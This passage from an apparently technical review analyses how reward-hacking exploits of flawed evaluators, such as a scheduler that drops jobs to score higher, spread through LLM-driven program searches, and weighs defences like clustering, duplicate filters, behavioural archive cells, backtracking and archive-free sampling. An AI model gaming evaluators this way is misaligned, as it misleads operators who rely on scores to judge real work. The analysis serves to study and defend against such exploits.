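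The list therefore did not help the fixed model find more of the known loopholes. But it contained rules that closed the loopholes rather than examples of strategies that used them, and any strategy that broke a rule no longer counted. Liu and colleagues also found that closing loopholes could push the search towards subtler ones. Their experiment does not show whether labelled exploits would warn an optimiser's model against exploiting the evaluator or teach it how to.

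Until someone tests this directly, the safer choice is to state the requirement ("Every scheduler must finish all 100 jobs") without showing the exploit. The operator can give the removed code to the inspector so that it can recognise it, and keep that code out of the prompt that asks for new programs. The evaluator still has to enforce the requirement.

A direct test could replay saved prompts in three versions: with no mention of the exploit, with the plain requirement, and with the labelled bad example. The parent and the other examples would stay the same. The operator would need to count uses of both the old exploit and any new ones, because a label could suppress the old exploit while encouraging new ones.

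## Limiting how much of the prompt one solution can fill

An operator can limit how much of the prompt similar candidates take up without knowing which of them are exploits. The operator can therefore use such limits before finding the evaluator's flaw, when they cannot yet write an admission check for it. The limits can slow an exploit's spread through the prompt, but they do not change the scores, so an exploit can still be the search's highest-scoring result.

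### One slot per group

One kind of limit groups similar candidates and puts only the best of each group in the prompt. In the base takeover model, the exploit then fills one of 20 slots, and a new candidate has a 4% chance of containing it (0.8 × 1/20). Without the limit, this chance rises to 80%. Over OPRO's default 200 steps, the LLM would write about 64 flawed candidates with the limit and about 1,230 without it.

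The other 19 slots stay open to candidates that don't exploit the evaluator, so the search for better ones continues. But a search that returns its highest scorer would still return the 94-point exploit. An operator who checks the best program in each group has only 20 to read, one of which is the exploit.

A single slot can have more than an equal share of the influence. If each position has 70% of the influence of the next, as in the earlier illustration, the last of 20 entries has 30% of the total. An exploit in that position would then appear in 24% of new candidates. Limiting the examples also doesn't affect which program is chosen as the parent. With α = 1, ShinkaEvolve's ranking rule chooses the best of 20 programs 28% of the time. If that program contains an exploit and its children keep it 80% of the time, 22% of new candidates would inherit it.

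The limit also depends on how the system groups schedulers. If it groups them by job order, the dropping rule can spread to five different orders and take five slots, which raises its share of new candidates to 20%.

Grouping by results works better against copies of one exploit. FunSearch would put 17 schedulers that share an exploit and all score 94 in one cluster, but it also favours high-scoring clusters. If the other clusters score 62, 59 and 48 and the temperature T is 10, it would draw from the exploit's cluster 92% of the time. Without clusters, it would draw one of the 17 copies more than 99% of the time, so grouping would make little difference.

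*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a system that comes close to limiting how many examples in a prompt can come from one family of solutions. In about a tenth of its calls, the system divides its archive into well-separated clusters, shows a larger model the best program from each, and asks for a program that belongs to none of those families. If one of the examples contains an exploit, the model is asked to avoid that program's design, but it could still carry the exploit into a new one. If the exploit has already spread to every cluster, all the examples will contain it.

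### Rejecting near-duplicates

ShinkaEvolve filters new programs before evaluating them. It turns the editable part of each program into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the code, and compares it with those of other programs on the same island. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, another LLM judges whether the program is meaningfully different. Lange and colleagues designed the filter to reduce the number of evaluations, not to stop exploits.

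Rejecting half of the flawed copies would roughly double the takeover time in the base model, but a filter that compares whole programs can miss an exploit copied into a program that looks different. For example, a longest-first scheduler and an arrival-order scheduler may share only the line that drops jobs, so the filter would probably admit both. The filter also compares programs only within the same island, so every island can admit its own copy of the exploit.

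Small edits are a harder case. Deleting a few characters turned one of the cache policies into an exploit, and the two versions probably had very similar embeddings, so the judge would have to decide whether the deletion mattered. If it called the change trivial, it would block the exploit by mistake. It could later reject the repair by making the same mistake about an edit that put the characters back.

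### Cells that each keep one program

A MAP-Elites archive limits the number of similar candidates by making them compete for the same cell. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for document search, gives each island a square grid whose axes are code length and how much a program's text differs from the rest. Further copies of an exploit with the same score, length and wording do not enter the grid, because a tie does not displace the program already in the cell.

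According to Tanveer, near-duplicates land in occupied cells and disappear, but this is true only if they score no higher than the occupant. The dropping rule adds a single line to a scheduler, so the flawed child usually lands in the same cell as its parent, which lacks the rule. The child then replaces the parent because it scores 94 points to the parent's 62. An exploit that works in both short and long programs can displace sound programs from every cell this way, much as one lineage could reach all 100 cells in *Rainbow Teaming*.

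Cells based on what a program does give better protection. LEVI can use features of a program's behaviour, such as its running time or its score on each test, as well as features of its code. The scheduler archive could sort programs by the number of jobs they finish. The 94-point exploit finishes four jobs, so it would never compete with schedulers that finish all 100. This would work even if nobody had identified the exploit, but someone would have to think of recording the number of finished jobs.

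Even then, the exploit could be chosen as a parent most often, because LEVI favours high scorers when it samples parents from the whole archive. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring solution from any cell.

Poudel and colleagues searched for cache policies with OpenEvolve, which assigned each program to a cell by the length of its code and how far its embedding was from those of other programs. Neither feature measured how much of the cache a policy kept, so a policy that kept everything could share a cell with one that obeyed the limit.

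### How an exploit crosses between islands

Islands slow the spread of an exploit because each prompt draws examples from only one island. If FunSearch has ten islands and an exploit has spread throughout one, only a tenth of the prompts contain it. If the model copies the exploit in 80% of the candidates it generates from those prompts, 8% of all new candidates would contain it.

FunSearch's reset spreads the exploit to other islands. Every four hours, the system ranks the islands by their best program, empties the worse half, and restarts each emptied island from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island (Romera-Paredes et al.).

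Suppose one of ten islands has an exploit that outscores every honest program. That island survives every reset. At the first reset, each of the five emptied islands has a one-in-five chance of receiving the exploit, so on average one does. If two islands then have it, both survive the next reset, and the chance for each emptied island rises to two in five. Once five islands have the exploit, all the survivors do, and every island has it after the next reset.

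| Resets | Islands with the exploit, on average | Flawed share of new candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 2 | 16% |
| 2 | 4 | 32% |
| 3 | 7.1 | 57% |
| 4 | 9.0 | 72% |

The averages are slightly lower than simple doubling would give (8 islands after the third reset and all 10 after the fourth) because in some runs the exploit spreads slowly at first. After four resets, or 16 hours, the exploit has a 76% chance of having reached every island. The last column assumes that the exploit takes over each new island before the next reset, and the calculation leaves out independent rediscovery.

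Other systems move programs between islands without emptying any. In RankEvolve, each island's top programs periodically migrate to neighbouring islands, but each program can migrate only once. An exploit can still spread further through the program's children, which count as new programs. ShinkaEvolve does not let an island's best program migrate. This would keep a single exploit on its island, but if the island contains several, all but the best can still migrate.

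More islands therefore help less if they also exchange programs more often. Poudel and colleagues increased the number of islands from three to nine or twelve, but they also shortened the migration interval from 20 to 10 or 5 and raised the migration rate from 0.15 to 0.25 or 0.30. Two of the four searches returned an exploit, and the other two found no strong policy, with best scores of 28.9 and 20.6. None of the four discovered the kind of signals that FRC uses. Extra diversity also brought only small gains in the molecular searches by Ran and colleagues.

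In the later search by Poudel and colleagues, the exploit that displaced a good policy came from an unrelated island. Islands can separate an exploit from a legitimate program for a while, but the final result comes from one ranking across all islands.

### Keeping candidates that are best on some tests

An optimiser can also compare candidates test by test instead of by average score. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method that keeps every candidate with the highest score on at least one test, but drops any that another candidate equals or beats on every test. The aim is to keep the search from getting stuck on one strategy, which, according to the paper, often happens when a search always edits the best candidate.

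The method then draws a parent at random from the remaining candidates. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), a candidate's chance is proportional to the number of tests on which it scores best or ties for best. If one scheduler is best on six of ten job lists and another is best on the other four, the first becomes the parent 60% of the time. The model then revises one part of the parent using the parent's outputs, scores and feedback. At this step, an exploit spreads when the revised candidate inherits it from its parent, rather than through examples from the archive.

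*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a case in which the rule protected a candidate prompt for solving maths problems. The candidate had a lower average score than the current best but did better on some problems, so it stayed available as a parent. A search that always edited the best candidate would have ignored it.

An exploit that works on every test defeats this protection. The job-dropping scheduler would score highest on all ten lists, so it would be the parent every time. The rule then concentrates the search on the exploit faster than OPRO's ranked list does. According to *AdaGEPA*, the rule removes the honest candidates only from the choice of parents, so they remain stored and an operator could recover them later.

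The rule gives more protection when an exploit affects only some tests. The OpenEvolve exploit that Oved and colleagues found in transaction scheduling affected only one of three workloads. If GEPA had scored the workloads separately, a program without the exploit that was best on the other two would have become the parent two-thirds of the time. GEPA would still have returned the program with the exploit if it had the highest average. If the evaluator reports only one overall score, the method picks the highest scorer.

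### Pruning the history

Another approach limits how much of the search's history reaches the prompt. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates general ideas from the experiments that test them. In the scheduler task, "take the longest jobs first" would be an idea, and a particular way of breaking ties would be an experiment. An LLM checks whether each proposed idea is new or belongs with an existing one.

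PACEvolve limits the number of experiments per idea. When an idea reaches the limit, the system replaces its detailed records with a short summary. The system also limits the number of active ideas and asks the model to discard the least promising ones when there are too many. A permanent record of discarded ideas helps the model avoid repeating them.

With a flawed evaluator, these rules would reduce the number of flawed programs in the prompt but keep the exploit as an idea. "Drop late jobs" would have the best results, so the model would have no reason to discard it. Legitimate ideas would look worse by comparison, and the permanent record could steer later proposals away from them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness with legitimate ideas, since pruning never removes the best idea so far, even if it is a dead end.

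They address this with *backtracking*, which returns the search to an earlier state when progress stalls. The system measures each improvement as a fraction of the remaining distance to a target:

R = (old best − new best) / (old best − target)

For the scheduler, we can use the running time in minutes and a target of zero. The exploit cuts the time from 38 minutes to six, so R is 32/38, or 0.84. PACEvolve keeps a running average of R and backtracks when the average falls below a threshold. If, for illustration, each step keeps 90% of the previous average and the threshold is 0.01, this single jump postpones backtracking by about 21 steps.

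When the search backtracks, it favours early states and removes the later history from the prompt. It may therefore return to a point before the exploit appeared, even if nobody has recognised the exploit. The evaluator is still flawed, so the search could find the exploit again.

The version with several islands could also spread the exploit. When an island stalls, PACEvolve either backtracks or combines the island's work with another's, and it is more likely to choose a partner that has made more progress since the start. The exploit has covered 92% of the distance from the initial time of 77 minutes to zero, compared with 51% for the best honest scheduler. PACEvolve would therefore tend to choose the island with the exploit as the partner for a stalled honest island.

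Yan and colleagues tested PACEvolve's components on the task of recovering an equation from data, with ten runs of 1,000 steps for each version. Pruning improved the average and best results, but the worst runs still made little progress. Adding backtracking eliminated those poor runs but made the best results slightly worse. The full system's typical error was about a fifth of OpenEvolve's. These results support using pruning to improve a search that doesn't exploit the evaluator, but they don't measure its effect on exploits. The researchers also ran separate tests on GPU kernels, but they first changed the evaluation script to address known reward hacking.

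### Searching without an archive

Independent sampling removes the archive from the prompt altogether, so no exploit can pass from one candidate to another by inheritance or imitation.

How much this lowers the best score depends on the task and the model. Oved and colleagues gave archive-based search and independent sampling the same number of tokens and removed the exploits they found. The table shows the ratio between the two methods' best scores, where a value above 1 favours the archive. Each range covers three optimisers.

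| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, the archive gained more than 5% only on Heilbronn. The average ratio over the same nine comparisons was 1.30 with Gemini but only 1.02 with GPT-5 mini, so the benefit of an archive does not depend only on the task.

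The GPT-5 mini figures may also understate the benefit. The comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, after the archive-based searches had used about a fifth of their recorded tokens. The searches' scores were still rising then, while scores from independent sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, so a repeat could change some of these results.

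Sequential conditioned sampling keeps part of the archive's benefit. It generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran successfully into the next prompts, regardless of score, and repeats this for a few rounds. On Heilbronn, it scored 9% higher than independent sampling, which fits the finding by Oved and colleagues that building on earlier programs helps with this problem.

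This method could also stop an exploit from taking over. If the share of new programs that copy the exploit is always 80% of its share of the examples, that share shrinks by a fifth in each round. An exploit in 5% of programs would be in about 1.6% after five rounds. The share could grow instead if high displayed scores or a striking trick made the model copy the exploit more often than its share of the examples would suggest. Even if the share shrinks, an exploit that appeared only once could be chosen as the final result, because the operator keeps the highest-scoring program from all the rounds.

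A better-designed archive may gain more than these comparisons suggest. Tanveer ran LEVI, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA with the same small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 750 evaluations each. On transaction scheduling, LEVI scored 67.6 on the paper's scale, ahead of OpenEvolve at 59.9 and GEPA at 54.4.

LEVI has the model generate a deliberately varied set of starting programs and keeps even the weak ones. Without this step, its result fell from 68.3 to 62.8 on transaction scheduling and from 50.2 to 42.3 on a task about renting cheap cloud computers. Using simpler features for the archive's cells made almost no difference on the first task but lowered the result by five points on the second. Each setting had only three runs. The tests show that an archive's design matters, but they don't measure how much better LEVI is than having no archive, because none of them included independent sampling.

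Sampling without an archive can still find exploits. On transaction scheduling, one archive-based candidate used as many tokens as 7.2 independent samples, so the tokens for 8,000 candidates would be enough for about 57,600 samples. If one sample in 8,000 contained the exploit, about seven would contain it. Checking the number of scheduled transactions would filter out all seven, and the other samples would be unaffected because their prompts contained no exploits.
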